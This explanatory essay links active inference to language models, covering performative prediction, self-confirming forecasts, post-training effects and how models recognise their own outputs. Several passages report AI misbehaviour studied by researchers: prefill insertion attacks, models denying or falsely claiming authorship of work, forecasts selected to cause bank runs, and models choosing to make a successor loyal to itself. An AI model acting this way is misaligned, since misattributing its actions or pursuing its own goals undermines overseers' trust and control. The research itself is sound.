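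DeFreitas describes an experiment by Lafargue and colleagues on a woman who had lost her senses of touch and pressure as well as proprioception. She squeezed a sensor with one hand until a bar on a screen reached a mark, then tried to reproduce the force with her other hand without feedback. She did as well as healthy people when judged by the first peak of force, though she reported no feeling of effort or fatigue.

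She could evidently produce a suitable force, but people with this loss are poor at judging movement. In an experiment by Farrer and colleagues, a woman without proprioception had to say whether a movement on a screen matched the movement of her hand on a joystick. She did worse than healthy people whether she moved the joystick herself or the experimenter moved it. This is hard for the forward-model account to explain, because on that account a copy of her motor command should have helped when she moved it herself. Patients without proprioception are also worse than healthy people at comparing weights when they can't see.

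How strongly these cases count against active inference depends on which of Adams and colleagues' two spinal circuits applies. If the muscle spindles had to excite the motor neuron, the patient could not move. Patients do move, so this can't be the only circuit. In the other circuit, the cortex excites the motor neuron and the sensory signal only inhibits it. The drive to the muscle is then $g_r(\mu-s)$, and without a sensory signal it stays at $g_r\mu$ however far the arm moves.

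A defender can therefore reply that a prediction still moves the limb, and that the patient has lost only the signal that reduces the drive as the arm approaches its target. But this loss has large effects. Suppose the arm moves against a springy resistance $k$ and stops where the drive equals $k$ times its position, $x$. With and without feedback, it stops at

$$x_{\text{with}} = \frac{g_r\,\mu}{g_r+k}, \qquad x_{\text{without}} = \frac{g_r\,\mu}{k}$$

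If the predicted position is 1, the reflex gain is 9 and the resistance is 1, the healthy arm stops at 0.9. Without feedback, the same signal would push the arm towards 9, so the patient would have to learn to send a signal a tenth as strong. If the resistance then doubled unexpectedly, her arm would reach only 0.45, while the healthy arm would still reach 0.82.

Relearning could explain why such patients can move at all and why they would need vision to correct their errors. But after relearning, the descending signal specifies how strongly the muscle should contract, which makes it hard to distinguish from a motor command.

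People who lose proprioception only temporarily have little time to relearn movement. In a 1972 experiment that DeFreitas cites, people could still move a body part after an anaesthetic blocked its proprioception, although they did not feel it move. However, anaesthetising the hand can spare the spindles of the forearm muscles that bend the fingers, so such a result does not prove that movement is possible without the reflex.

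Vision doesn't solve the problem for active inference either. If the patient predicted the sight of her arm rising and acted until she saw it rise, her brain would have to convert a visual error into muscle activity, because no spinal reflex connects the eyes to the biceps. That conversion requires an inverse model, which active inference was supposed to make unnecessary. Vision also can't explain how the woman in Lafargue and colleagues' experiment reproduced a force without feedback.

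These patients do fit the theory in one respect. They receive no proprioceptive evidence that the limb is still, so nothing contradicts their intention to move it, and they should be able to start a movement without sensory attenuation.

The objection is most serious for the claim that reflexes produce all movement by fulfilling predictions. A weaker version, in which descending signals can also drive the muscles directly, is compatible with the evidence from these patients. In that version, losing sensory feedback, which is estimated to supply a third of the force, would weaken a movement without preventing it.

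## Formal arguments about AI systems whose outputs are predictions

Neuroscientists disagree about whether the signals that descend to the spinal cord are predictions or commands. There is less room for dispute about a language model's outputs, because developers first train the model to predict text. It outputs a probability for each possible next token (a word or piece of a word). These predictions can also affect the world. As with bodies in active inference, this raises the questions of how a prediction becomes an act and what the system should infer from having acted.

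### From a predicted word to an act

Suppose the text so far is "The kettle is", and the model gives "on" a probability of 0.6, "hot" 0.3 and all other tokens together 0.1. At this point the output is only a forecast. A separate program then picks one token at random according to these probabilities, say "hot", and adds it to the text. The longer text becomes the model's input for the next prediction. The token may also have effects outside the model. A person may read the sentence and keep her hand off the kettle, or, if the text is a computer command, software may execute it.

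The sampling program does the job of the reflex, but it writes the chosen token in one step, with no weight or delay to overcome. No sensory evidence contradicts the prediction beforehand, so a language model doesn't need sensory attenuation to start writing.

The problem of watching without imitating does have a counterpart in models that predict dialogue. Such a model predicts the user's lines as well as its own, and would write both if the program kept sampling. Chat software stops sampling when the model produces an end-of-turn marker. This resembles the gate in the handwriting model, which withheld a prediction instead of reducing its precision.

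### Language models as an unusual case of active inference

Kulveit, von Stengel and Leventov (2023), in *Predictive Minds*, argue that language models already fit active inference in most respects. Training builds a generative model and adjusts it to reduce prediction error, a process they compare to perception. The sensory input is text, which they liken to only ever overhearing conversations that switch every few minutes to another year, place and set of speakers. Such a listener would struggle to tell a fantasy tale from a report. They suggest that the same difficulty explains some hallucinations, the false statements that language models present as fact.

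They also count the model's outputs as actions. People publish the outputs, carry out plans that contain them, feed them into other software and pick up ideas from them. Some of the results end up as text on the internet, where a later model may train on them.

According to Kulveit and colleagues, language models in 2023 lacked a fast path from action back to perception. A person who moves her hand sees it move at once, but developers trained a new generation of a language model only about once a year, and the effects of the old model's outputs mostly did not reach the new one. Kulveit and colleagues expected developers to close this gap for commercial reasons. Developers could train a model on web text that includes earlier outputs, fine-tune it (train it further) on its conversations with users, or let it learn continuously from those conversations. Successive models would also have to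 be similar enough to identify with one another.

The paper forecasts that closing the loop would make language models more like agents, and that they would learn to change the world to fit their predictions. The drive to do so would come from reducing prediction error, even if nobody tried to build an agent. This forecast is deduced from the theory, and the paper reports no experiment to test it.

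They also expect acting to improve a model's knowledge of itself. Someone watching dozens of security camera feeds could find herself on screen by waving a hand. In the 2024 interview *Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit*, Filan replies that she could also look for the desk with all the monitors. Acting is therefore not the only way to find out, but it is a good one, because a wave on screen that matches the timing she chose is unlikely to be a coincidence.

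The forecast doesn't specify which predictions a model would make true. In active inference, evolution has fixed some of an organism's expectations, such as its expected body temperature. A cold person can't remove the prediction error by coming to expect the cold, so she has to warm up. Kulveit agrees in the interview that a model trained only to predict text has nothing equivalent, and says that without fixed expectations a system would by default make its environment more predictable. He suggests that later training partly provides such expectations by fixing beliefs about what a helpful assistant would say. Filan objects that people can undo the safety part of this training for under a hundred dollars, even in very large models, so it can hardly be as fundamental to a model as body temperature is to an animal.

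Pezzulo, Parr and colleagues (2024), in *Generating meaning*, see a deeper difference between organisms and language models. An organism's generative model has to capture and control the sensory consequences of action, and every intervention in the world tests it. They argue that genuine understanding requires this testing, which passively trained AI lacks. Kulveit and colleagues, responding to an earlier version of this argument, think the difference may mostly disappear as the loop between a model's actions and its perceptions tightens.

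Both sides agree that the loop matters, but they disagree about whether adding it late is enough. Kulveit partly concedes in the interview that it may not be. He guesses that a model trained mostly without acting will have trouble acquiring a sound understanding of causes afterwards. Pezzulo, Parr and Friston (2025), in *Shared worlds, shared minds*, add that organisms learn what matters to them by sensing the state of their own bodies. A faster loop between a language model and the internet would not give the model this way of learning.

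### How far the loop had closed by 2026

Tschantz points out in an online comment on Kulveit's ideas that one loop has existed from the start, because every sampled token returns as input. The context window, the text a model can take in at once, is both what the model observes and what it acts on. Organisms usually have to change the world to change their sensations, whereas a language model writes directly into its own input. It can also change its input through the world, for instance by asking a question that leads the user to type an expected answer. Kulveit accepts that this is a loop, but compares it to a short-term memory that never gets stored, because the conversation doesn't alter the trained model.

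By 2026, developers had added others.

| Loop | What comes back | Effect on the trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | The model's own token | None |
| Tool use | The result of a search or a program | None by itself |
| Reinforcement learning | A reward for the outcome | Higher reward |
| Retraining on text that includes model output | The model's words and people's responses to them | Better prediction |

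A model that runs a program, reads the error message and corrects the code receives the result of its action within seconds. Reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded outputs more likely, can then train the model on many such attempts. In 2025, Pezzulo and colleagues still described training as almost exclusively passive. That description fits the first stage, in which a model learns from existing text, but not reinforcement learning with tools.

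The forecast by Kulveit and colleagues depends on a loop that changes the trained model and still rewards prediction. Of the four loops in the table, only retraining does both. Retraining is slow, and its effect is diluted because one model's outputs make up a small part of the training text and developers may filter them out. AI systems in 2026 therefore acted and perceived the results, but mostly through loops other than the one in the forecast.

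Reinforcement learning also weakens the comparison with active inference. After this training, the probability a model assigns to a token no longer estimates how often that token would come next in human writing, because it also reflects how much reward similar outputs received. A critic can say that reward has replaced prediction as the objective, and that the outputs are predictions only in format.

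A defender can answer that reward acts like a prior belief. In a common form of reinforcement learning, training penalises the model for moving away from its original predictions. If $p_0(x)$ is the original probability of an answer $x$, $r(x)$ is its reward and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty, the best possible result is

$$p(x) \propto p_0(x)\,e^{r(x)/\beta}$$

Suppose the original model gives a rude answer a probability of 0.9 and a polite one 0.1. If the reward multiplies the weight of the polite answer by nine, each answer ends up with a probability of 0.5. This calculation has the same form as Bayesian updating, with the reward in place of evidence, so one can describe the trained model as predicting what a well-rated assistant would say.

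But the formula works for any reward, so, as with the complete class theorem, being able to redescribe the behaviour as prediction doesn't show that prediction explains it. *The two conceptions of Active Inference* distinguishes active inference as a design for an intelligent system from active inference as a general theory of agency. The defender's answer supports only the general theory, and is little help in predicting what a particular model will do.

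### When a model treats its own choice as evidence

A model can draw false conclusions from its own outputs when they are fed back to it as inputs. Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, traced this error to the difference between watching an expert and acting in the expert's place.

Suppose there are two equally likely tasks, and an expert who knows which one applies goes left with probability 0.9 in the first and 0.1 in the second. A model that doesn't know the task sees the expert go left. That is good evidence for the first task:

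$$P(\text{first}\mid\text{left}) = \frac{0.5\times0.9}{0.5\times0.9+0.5\times0.1} = 0.9$$

The probability that the expert will go left again is then $0.9\times0.9+0.1\times0.1 = 0.82$.

Now the model acts instead of the expert. It gives left and right a probability of 0.5 each, and the sampler happens to pick left. If the model updates on this left as it would on the expert's, it again assigns a probability of 0.9 to the first task and 0.82 to another left, although a random draw contains no information about the task. A second left would raise these probabilities to about 0.99 and 0.89. Without feedback, half of such runs would end with the model nearly certain of the wrong task.

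Ortega and colleagues' solution is to treat the model's choice as an intervention, a value that the agent set itself and that is therefore no evidence about its usual causes. Causal inference writes this as $do(\text{left})$. The expert's choice depended on the task but the model's did not, so the factors 0.9 and 0.1 drop out of the calculation:

$$P(\text{first}\mid do(\text{left})) = P(\text{first}) = 0.5$$

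The probability of going left next time also stays at 0.5.

One example of the error is an imaginary fast-food assistant that guesses that cheeseburgers are on the menu. The customer corrects it twice, but it keeps returning to cheeseburgers. The proposed explanation is that the assistant treats its own earlier sentence as evidence about the menu.

However, a model should not always ignore what it has written. Ortega and colleagues point out that inferring the hidden fact from the choice is correct if the choice comes first and determines the fact. If a model writes that the heroine of its story is a sailor, that makes her one, and later sentences should agree. But writing that cheeseburgers are on the menu doesn't put them there. To tell these cases apart, the model needs to know what causes what, which may not be clear from the words alone.

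Ortega and colleagues also simulated a gambling task with five levers. The best lever paid out with probability 0.75 and each of the others with probability 0.25. The expert to be imitated chose the best lever 60 per cent of the time and each of the others 10 per cent. Over twenty rounds, a model that treated its choices as evidence settled on a wrong lever in two of three runs. In one of these, it pulled the same wrong lever 19 times, though only five of the twenty rounds paid out. When the model treated its choices as interventions, it tried more levers and mostly chose the best one by the end of each of the three runs.

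Three runs of each kind only illustrate the result, but the probabilities explain it. The deluded model treats choosing a lever as 6 to 1 evidence that the lever is the best one rather than any particular alternative. A failure to pay out is 3 to 1 evidence against it. Together these favour the lever by 2 to 1 even though it has just failed, and the model becomes more confident each time it chooses the lever again and gets no payout.

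For a language model, the hidden fact may be what the user wants or knows. If the user's words make this clear, the two ways of calculating give nearly the same answer. They can differ greatly when the request is vague and the model can't ask for more information.

Training can teach a model to treat its own choices correctly. In what Ortega and colleagues call counterfactual teaching, the model makes a choice, and an expert who knows the task then shows what they would have done at that point. Training penalises the model for giving the expert's choice a low probability, not for the choice it made. Because the model's choices during training don't depend on the hidden task, the model learns that they are not evidence about the task. Ordinary prediction training is enough to teach the model how to treat input from outside.

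This method needs an expert who can respond during training. Recordings are not enough, because once the model acts differently from the recorded expert, the rest of the recording no longer applies. Ortega and colleagues left this problem open. The model must also distinguish its own tokens from the user's, which multiplies the cases it has to learn. Three tokens that can each take two values give 8 possible texts. If each token can also be either observed or self-produced, there are 64 cases.

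### Discounting the choice or the feedback

Ortega and colleagues compare interventions with the efference copy, which is thought to help the brain tell its own actions from outside events. Kulveit and colleagues likewise recommend distinguishing a model's outputs from the user's inputs, and compare a model that can't do so with a person who has delusions of control.

Precision attenuation and intervention both discount something the agent caused. Attenuation discounts the sensations that follow an action, while an intervention discounts only the choice of action as evidence about the hidden task. The difference matters when the model receives feedback. Suppose the correct direction succeeds with probability 0.75 and the wrong one with probability 0.25, and the model goes left and fails. The table shows the probability it then gives to the first task, in which left is usually correct. With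 a weight of one ninth, the failure shifts the log odds by a ninth of the proper amount, as would cutting the precision of a normally distributed error to a ninth.

| Treatment of the choice | Failure at full weight | Failure at one-ninth weight |
|---|---|---|
| As evidence | 0.75 | 0.89 |
| As an intervention | 0.25 | 0.47 |

Only 0.25 is correct. The model that treats its choice as evidence still favours the first task after failing at it. The model that discounts feedback learns almost nothing from the failure, even if it treats its choice correctly.

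A person can still learn whether a movement succeeded if only the signals from the moving limb are briefly reduced. But an AI agent that discounted all feedback throughout a long task would carry on with a failed plan. The forward model is a closer parallel to an intervention, because it treats the action as known and any unexpected result as evidence about the world.

### Forecasts that make themselves true

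A model may also output a forecast that changes the event it describes. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls such predictions performative. A bank that expects a borrower to default charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. A prediction can also make the predicted event less likely. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) gives the example of a medical prediction, which may be made to help prevent the predicted illness.

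Let $f(p)$ be the probability of an event after someone publishes the forecast $p$. The forecast is self-confirming if

$$f(p) = p$$

In a simplified version of a coin example by Perdomo and colleagues, announcing a forecast $p$ makes the chance of heads $f(p) = 0.7 + 0.2(p-0.5)$. If the forecaster announces 0.7, the chance becomes 0.74. If she then announces 0.74, it becomes 0.748. Repeated revision moves the forecast toward 0.75, where the forecast and the chance agree. Mathematicians call such a value a fixed point. Perdomo and colleagues call a model at such a point performatively stable, because retraining it on the data its own use produces returns the same model.

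The forecaster can lower her expected error by departing from the stable forecast. If she announces the stable forecast of 0.75, her expected squared error is 0.1875. If she announces 0.833, the chance of heads rises only to 0.767, so her forecast is wrong, yet her expected squared error falls to about 0.183. Exaggerating makes the coin more predictable, which reduces her expected error by more than misstating the chance increases it.

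A question may also have several self-confirming forecasts. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, describe a newspaper's AI that forecasts the probability that customers will rush to withdraw their money from a bank. Readers react to the forecast, and forecasts of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9 are all self-confirming.

The expected squared error of a self-confirming forecast $p$ is $p(1-p)$. This is 0.09 for both 0.1 and 0.9, so selection for accuracy wouldn't favour either. If the higher forecast were 0.95 instead, its expected error would be 0.0475. A forecaster could honestly report either 0.1 or 0.95, but selection for accuracy would favour 0.95, which makes a bank run almost certain.

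By contrast, if the woman's reflexes bring her arm to whatever position she predicts, every position within reach is a fixed point and predicting any of them would be equally accurate, so her intention determines where the arm goes. A language model without fixed expectations has no equivalent of this intention. Where some fixed points allow more accurate predictions than others, a training method that rewards accuracy could determine the outcome instead.

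### Which training methods reward influence

Training on fixed text doesn't reward a model for influencing what it predicts, because its predictions can't change the text. This remains true even if people later act on the model's outputs, as long as the results don't affect its training.

*Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) describes repeated retraining as a cycle in which developers optimise a model and its use then changes the data. Each round takes the latest data as given, so it rewards fitting the changes that the previous forecast caused, not causing changes that make the outcome easier to predict. In the bank example, a forecaster who starts at 0.5 and each time announces the probability that the last announcement produced drifts down to 0.1, while one who starts at 0.7 drifts up to 0.9. The starting point, not the expected error, determines which value the forecaster reaches.

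*The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) extends this to a broad class of methods that learn continuously. A method converges to stability if its average loss approaches that of the best single model judged on the same data. The comparison keeps the data fixed, so a method's influence on the data doesn't count in its favor.

This supports only part of the forecast by Kulveit and colleagues. Retraining can bring a model and the world into agreement, partly by changing the world. A drive to change the world requires more, namely that training rewards the model for the change. Some closed loops could do that:

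| Training method | Does it reward influence that makes forecasts more accurate? |
|---|---|
| Prediction of fixed text | No |
| Repeated retraining | No, though it can lead to a self-confirming forecast |
| Keeping whichever deployed version was most accurate | Yes |
| Reinforcement learning for accurate forecasts about events the model affects | Yes |
| Reinforcement learning for completing tasks | Only if accuracy helps to earn the reward |

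Suppose a newspaper tries two versions of its AI on two similar banks. One forecasts a run with probability 0.1 and the other with probability 0.95, and publishing each forecast makes a run as likely as forecast. If the newspaper measures squared error over many such trials and keeps the better version, it will keep the second, which causes runs. Neither version needs to have planned this, because the selection happens outside the model.

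Reinforcement learning on tasks can reward influence much more directly. For example, a model can earn a higher rating by persuading the user that its work is good. This is a reason for concern about such systems, but it doesn't confirm the active-inference forecast, because the model is rewarded for high ratings, not for making the world more predictable.

Methods that don't reward influencing events can still fail to find an accurate or beneficial forecast. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) shows that stable forecasts can be arbitrarily worse than the best available one, and that in some cases retraining converges to the worst one.

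### Scoring rules and other remedies

A scoring rule scores a forecast against the outcome. It is proper if an honest forecast earns the highest expected score when the forecast can't affect the outcome. Negative squared error and the logarithmic score, which developers use to train language models on text, are both proper.

Oesterheld and colleagues proved that when forecasts influence outcomes, for every strictly proper scoring rule there are cases in which the best-scoring forecast is not self-confirming, even when only one self-confirming forecast exists. They also simulated 948 random situations, each with five possible outcomes. The distance between the best-scoring forecast and the probabilities it brought about, measured across all five probabilities together, averaged 0.10. These situations were simple and artificial, so the figure is not an estimate of the error in real systems.

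If there are only two possible outcomes and a known limit on how strongly the forecast affects the event, a scoring rule designed by Oesterheld and colleagues can make the error as small as one likes. However, the rule rewards accuracy much more at some probabilities than at others. If a change in the forecast shifts the event's probability by at most half as much, and the designer tolerates an error of 0.01, accuracy counts about 360 times as much near a probability of two thirds as near one half. An AI trained this way might forecast badly wherever accuracy has little effect on its score. Oesterheld and colleagues proved that every rule that achieves such accuracy has a similar drawback.

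The special rule still favours some self-confirming forecasts over others, either those with the highest probability or those with the lowest, depending on its design. For the bank, a designer could choose the version that favours 0.1 over 0.95, but would first have to decide which outcome is better.

With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can guarantee an arbitrarily small error. The two-outcome solution could therefore help with yes-or-no forecasts but not with ordinary text, where each token is one of many thousands of possibilities.

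Oesterheld and colleagues therefore also recommend changing the training procedure. If each update holds the outcome probabilities fixed while it adjusts the forecast, the forecasts become honest under suitable conditions and training doesn't select among fixed points by their score. Prediction markets are another option. When each trader has little influence on the price, none gains much by manipulating the event, and the market's forecast ends up close to a fixed point. Neither method ensures a good fixed point. For example, the bank forecast could still settle at 0.9 if it started above 0.6.

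Earlier researchers proposed asking an AI what would happen if nobody saw its forecast. Developers could train it by keeping some forecasts secret and scoring only those. This removes the reward for influencing events, but the answer may no longer hold once people read it. For example, the AI might report a 30 per cent chance of a bank run if nobody sees its forecast. If a newspaper then prints that number, the bank's customers will respond to it and the chance will change.

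## Tests on trained language models and robots

If reinforcement learning turns a language model's predictions into something closer to actions, it may make the model worse at predicting. Researchers can test this by comparing a base model, trained only to predict existing text, with the assistant that developers make from it through further training (post-training).

### Does learning to act make a model predict worse?

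The largest comparison uses transcripts of psychology experiments with about 208,000 participants. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026), in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, measured how much probability each model gave to the response each person actually made. In three families of models, the base model predicted people's responses better than its post-trained version in almost every direct comparison. The average difference was small, at 0.11 standard deviations for models tuned to follow instructions and 0.14 for models tuned to reason. But it grew from 0.02 in the second generation of Qwen models to 0.16 in Qwen3.5, while the base models kept improving.

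A tuned model could do worse on this measure just by being overconfident, even if it still ranked the most common human response first. Binz and colleagues therefore also looked at accuracy, which depends only on the model's first choice. Accuracy fell too, so overconfidence can't be the whole explanation.

Two years earlier, Li, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting vs. Acting*, had found a similar loss for ordinary text. Their measure was perplexity. If a model gives the actual tokens of a text the probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_N$, then

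$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p_i\right)$$

Lower perplexity means better prediction. A model that gives two successive tokens probabilities of 0.5 and 0.125 has a perplexity of 4, as if it had chosen among four equally likely tokens each time.

Li and colleagues compared the base models Llama 2 and OLMo with versions tuned on human preferences. The tuned versions had higher perplexity on all nine collections of text, which included web pages, news and even the kind of chat conversations the tuning was meant to suit. Their perplexity remained higher after further training on each collection. A separate test counted how many wrong tokens each model ranked above the correct last word of a story passage. Tuning raised the average from 7.6 to 10.0 in the smaller Llama 2 model and from 6.2 to 8.6 in the larger one, so the tuned models were worse at ranking possible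 next words as well as at estimating their exact probabilities.

Li and colleagues propose that a tuned model keeps to text it can predict. When it continued its own writing, the token it rated most likely had an average probability of nearly 0.9, compared with less than 0.7 for a base model. They also collected 100 answers to each of 80 prompts. On average, the most common sequence of ten tokens appeared in 60 of the 100 tuned answers, and longer passages recurred in the same order, like the headings of an outline. They argue that an agent can carry out a long plan only if the plan's later steps are predictable, so some loss of general predictive ability may be unavoidable.

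This is close to Kulveit and colleagues' expectation that a system without fixed expectations would make its surroundings more predictable. But here the surroundings are only the model's own text, and the tuning rewarded answers that people preferred, so predictable text may simply be a safe way to earn that reward.

*Predicting vs. Acting* covered only a few models, all now old, and Li and colleagues could not afford to repeat the training from different random starting points. A newer paper, *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026), reports a result consistent with theirs. It measures the gap between a model's random choices and the probabilities it was meant to follow as the share of probability that would have to move to make the two match. In the OLMo-2 models, this share was 0.24 before post-training and 0.32, 0.41 and 0.44 after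 its three successive stages. Continued training on material without instructions did not cause a similar increase. The base models were also poor at the task, and all of them failed when choosing among five options.

Other tests found that tuning caused no loss, or even a gain. *Epidemiology of Large Language Models* (2025) tested models' knowledge of how characteristics are distributed in real populations. In every model family, the tuned version did at least as well as the base model, although all of them did badly. In *Flipping the Dialogue*, Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) measured perplexity on messages that real users had sent to a chatbot. An 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model scored 98 before tuning and 26 after it. The base model may have scored worse just because it was unfamiliar with the chat format. After Naous and colleagues trained it on real users' messages, its perplexity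 fell to 5.6, and it was a better starting point for this training than the tuned version.

Binz and colleagues also tested Centaur, a model further trained on human responses. This training improved its predictions of responses in new tasks by 0.28 standard deviations, so post-training need not damage prediction. The damage seems to come from training towards some other goal, and nobody has shown that a large enough model could not do well at both prediction and that goal.

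### Recognising its own words

A model can treat its own choices as interventions only if it can distinguish them from text that someone else wrote. G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, looked for signs of this distinction in the model's entropy, which measures how widely it spreads its probabilities across possible tokens and is zero when one token is certain.

Five tuned models from different developers answered the same 20 prompts, and each model then read all the answers. Every model had lower entropy on its own answers than on any other model's. The base version of Llama 3.1 and tuned models with only about 2 billion parameters showed no such difference. In OLMo-3, the effect first appeared after training on example conversations, and only in text marked as the assistant's turn. Later stages of training extended it to text without that marking.

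The cause may simply be that a model's own tokens are mostly ones to which it assigned high probability, so they cause little surprise when they return as input. G. and Lindsey found an internal signal that tracks this surprise, and changing the signal changed the entropy of the next prediction. Text by someone else should have the same effect if the model assigns it high probability, so low entropy does not require a representation of who wrote the text.

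The effect also differs from precision attenuation in that these models become more certain when the input is their own output, whereas Brown and colleagues' simulated subject became less certain about a force while producing it. It is closer to the behavior of the network that Idei and colleagues trained, whose sensory areas formed very precise expectations when the robot moved the object itself. That comparison is still loose, because entropy measures the model's certainty about the next token, not the weight it gives to the token it has just read.

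Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, tested more directly whether a model recognizes its own output. In an experiment described in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), a Claude model read a sentence and had to name the first word that came to mind. The experimenters wrote a random word into its answer (a technique called prefilling), then asked the model whether it had meant to say that word or whether it was an accident. The model usually answered, correctly, that the word was an accident.

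The experimenters next altered the model's internal activity while it processed the original sentence, adding the pattern that represents the prefilled word. Across 50 pairs of sentences and words, the model now often accepted the word as intended and made up a reason for having chosen it. Adding the pattern for an unrelated word did not have this effect, nor did adding the right pattern only after the prefilled word had appeared. The experimenters also checked that the model could still copy out the sentence, in case they had simply overwritten it.

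This looks like the comparison in the forward-model account, with an earlier representation of the coming word in place of the predicted sensation. When the word matches that representation, the model identifies it as its own. But a match between outcome and intention is weak evidence of authorship, since the model in the experiment accepted a word it had not produced. The same test would fail whenever someone inserted a word that the model was about to choose anyway. It could also lead a model to deny producing an unlikely token that the sampler had picked.

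The result also doesn't show that the model stores an intention and later looks it up, because the model may instead work out afresh what it would have said, using the altered record of the sentence. The prefilled words were random, which makes the mismatch easy to detect, and the model made the judgement only when asked. G. and Lindsey found that explicit recognition of a prefill uses a different mechanism from the change in entropy, and that the recognition mechanism becomes active only just before the model gives its verdict. This is evidence against the idea that a model continuously checks its words as it writes them.

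In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) ran a harder test, using plausible insertions. They began with 1,527 harmless questions, such as whether the model prefers indie or blockbuster games. For each model, they kept only the questions it answered the same way in seven different wordings. They then inserted text favouring one of the options into the model's reasoning, the start of its answer or an earlier turn. Afterwards they asked the model whether any of its text had come from someone else.

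When the inserted text opposed its usual preference, Claude Opus 4.5 detected between 9 and 35 per cent of the insertions, depending on where they were. It never reported an insertion in unaltered text. When the question was more helpful, it detected 95 per cent of the insertions into its reasoning, so the lower figures underestimate its ability.

Detecting an insertion and resisting it were largely separate. The table gives the share of Opus 4.5's responses in which only one happened.

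| Place of the inserted text | Detected it but followed it | Resisted it without detecting it |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the answer | 28% | 12% |
| Reasoning | 11% | 25% |
| Earlier turn | 4% | 28% |

An unfamiliar style mainly affected whether a model reported the insertion, while an unfamiliar preference mainly affected whether it returned to its usual answer. A model can therefore return to its usual answer without judging who wrote the text, much as people in the walking study that Friston discusses corrected for a disturbance without noticing it.

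In longer tasks, the answers depended on cues that have little to do with authorship. When Wang and colleagues showed Opus 4.5 a record of harmful actions attributed to it, it denied authorship of 88 per cent of them. They had no comparable records that the model had actually produced, so a general tendency to deny bad behaviour would give the same figure. GPT-5.2 and Gemini were more likely to claim coding work as their own when it had succeeded. Claude Opus 4.6 denied authorship of almost all coding work, including most of its own successes. The testing software had left hidden formatting tags in some transcripts, and Opus 4.5 cited these tags as evidence that it had not written the text.

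These tests all leave the text inside a conversation, where the model can compare it with what it would have written at that point. Models do much worse when the text stands alone. *Know Thyself?* (2025) reports that models did little better than chance when asked which of ten models had written a passage. When asked only whether they had written it themselves, most scored below 90 per cent, which is about what always answering "no" would score if each model had written a tenth of the passages. But in earlier experiments, summarised in *From Implicit to Explicit* (2025), several tuned models recognised their own summaries or continuations. The ability evidently depends a good deal on the task and the wording of the question.

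### Building on earlier text

Poor recognition matters most when the earlier text is wrong. If each token has a 1 per cent chance of introducing a serious error, about 63 per cent of 100-token texts will contain at least one. Li and colleagues think the real rate is probably higher, because earlier errors become part of the context for later tokens. They compare this to a snowball, citing work by Muru Zhang and colleagues on hallucinations, but did not measure the effect themselves.

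Wang and colleagues' experiment measures part of the effect. They inserted reasoning into Opus 4.5's turn in favour of an option it had consistently rejected, and the model followed that reasoning in about half of the cases. This indicates how strongly text in the model's own turn can influence what follows, even against a stable preference. It isn't a rate of snowballing errors, because the reasoning came from outside the model and concerned a harmless preference.

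Uncertainty can build up in a similar way. G. and Lindsey had the base version of Llama 3.1 continue web pages while they varied how strongly the sampler favoured likely tokens. The model's entropy fell as the text grew longer when the sampler strongly favoured likely tokens, rose when it picked unlikely tokens more often, and stayed roughly level with ordinary sampling. The model's later confidence depended partly on its earlier random draws, although these carried no new information about the subject of the page. This resembles the error that Ortega and colleagues describe, but it may not be an error here, because an odd sentence does make the rest of a text harder to predict.

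### Whose turn it is

A chat model predicts the user's words and its own through the same output, and a marker at the start of each turn names the speaker whose words it is to predict. The software that runs the model, rather than the probabilities themselves, makes one prediction a forecast and the other an act. It samples words from the model's predictions until the model ends the assistant's turn, then waits for the user to type.

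The marker that names the speaker has the same function as the identity label that could keep an observer's arm still. Its advantage is that the model doesn't have to infer who is about to act. But anyone who controls the transcript can forge the marker, which makes prefilling possible.

Naous and colleagues measured how well chat models can predict what a user will say. They told each model to play a user who had asked a multiple-choice question. A simulated assistant said it wasn't sure and asked the user for the answer. In 2,000 trials per model, GPT-4o offered an answer about 61 per cent of the time, as if it were the assistant. The other chat models did so in 20 to 37 per cent of trials. Models that the researchers had trained specifically on users' messages did so in less than 10 per cent.

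Some of those answers may not be failures, since a real user might also guess, and the experiment had no human comparison. That possibility doesn't as easily explain why models differed on the same test. Chat models told to play the user were also bad at ending conversations. On a scale where 100 means that a model ends them exactly when real users do, they scored between 1 and 15, while the best of the specially trained models scored 64.

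In these failures, the model's habits as an assistant distort its prediction of someone else. Active inference has the reverse problem, since predicting someone else's movement might cause one's own muscles to move. One reason for the difference could be that post-training usually adjusts only the assistant's turns. G. and Lindsey found that tuned models have much lower entropy in those turns than in the user's, which means they predict the role they were trained on more confidently.

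The leak in the other direction would occur if a model failed to end its turn, or the software missed the end-of-turn marker, and sampling continued into the user's next message. This would just look odd in ordinary conversation, but it would be more serious if the model had asked permission to delete files, because it might predict the user's "yes, go ahead" and treat its own prediction as consent. Naous and colleagues asked the models to write the user's part, so their figures don't measure how often this happens.

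### Descriptions of AI that come true

A model trained to predict text also learns what people write about AI systems. When software then presents it as an AI assistant, the model may be most likely to predict that the assistant behaves as those texts describe. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* by training four 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on about 550 billion tokens of text.

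One model learned from ordinary web text. The second learned from web text without documents that discussed AI or stories about evil machines, with other documents repeated to replace the missing text. The third and fourth learned from ordinary text plus about 1 per cent of artificial documents. The third model's artificial documents described AI systems choosing harmful actions in difficult situations, and the fourth model's described them choosing acceptable ones.

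Each test question described a situation and offered two actions. In one, an AI system designing its successor could make the successor loyal either to the developers' goals or to the system's own. The artificial documents covered situations like those in one set of 2,671 questions, but Tice and colleagues kept a second set of 1,503 questions out of the documents. The table shows how often each model chose the harmful action.

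| Training text | Situations covered by the documents | Situations held back |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Without discussion of AI | 31% | 22% |
| With added harmful AI behaviour | 51% | 40% |
| With added good AI behaviour | 9% | 6% |

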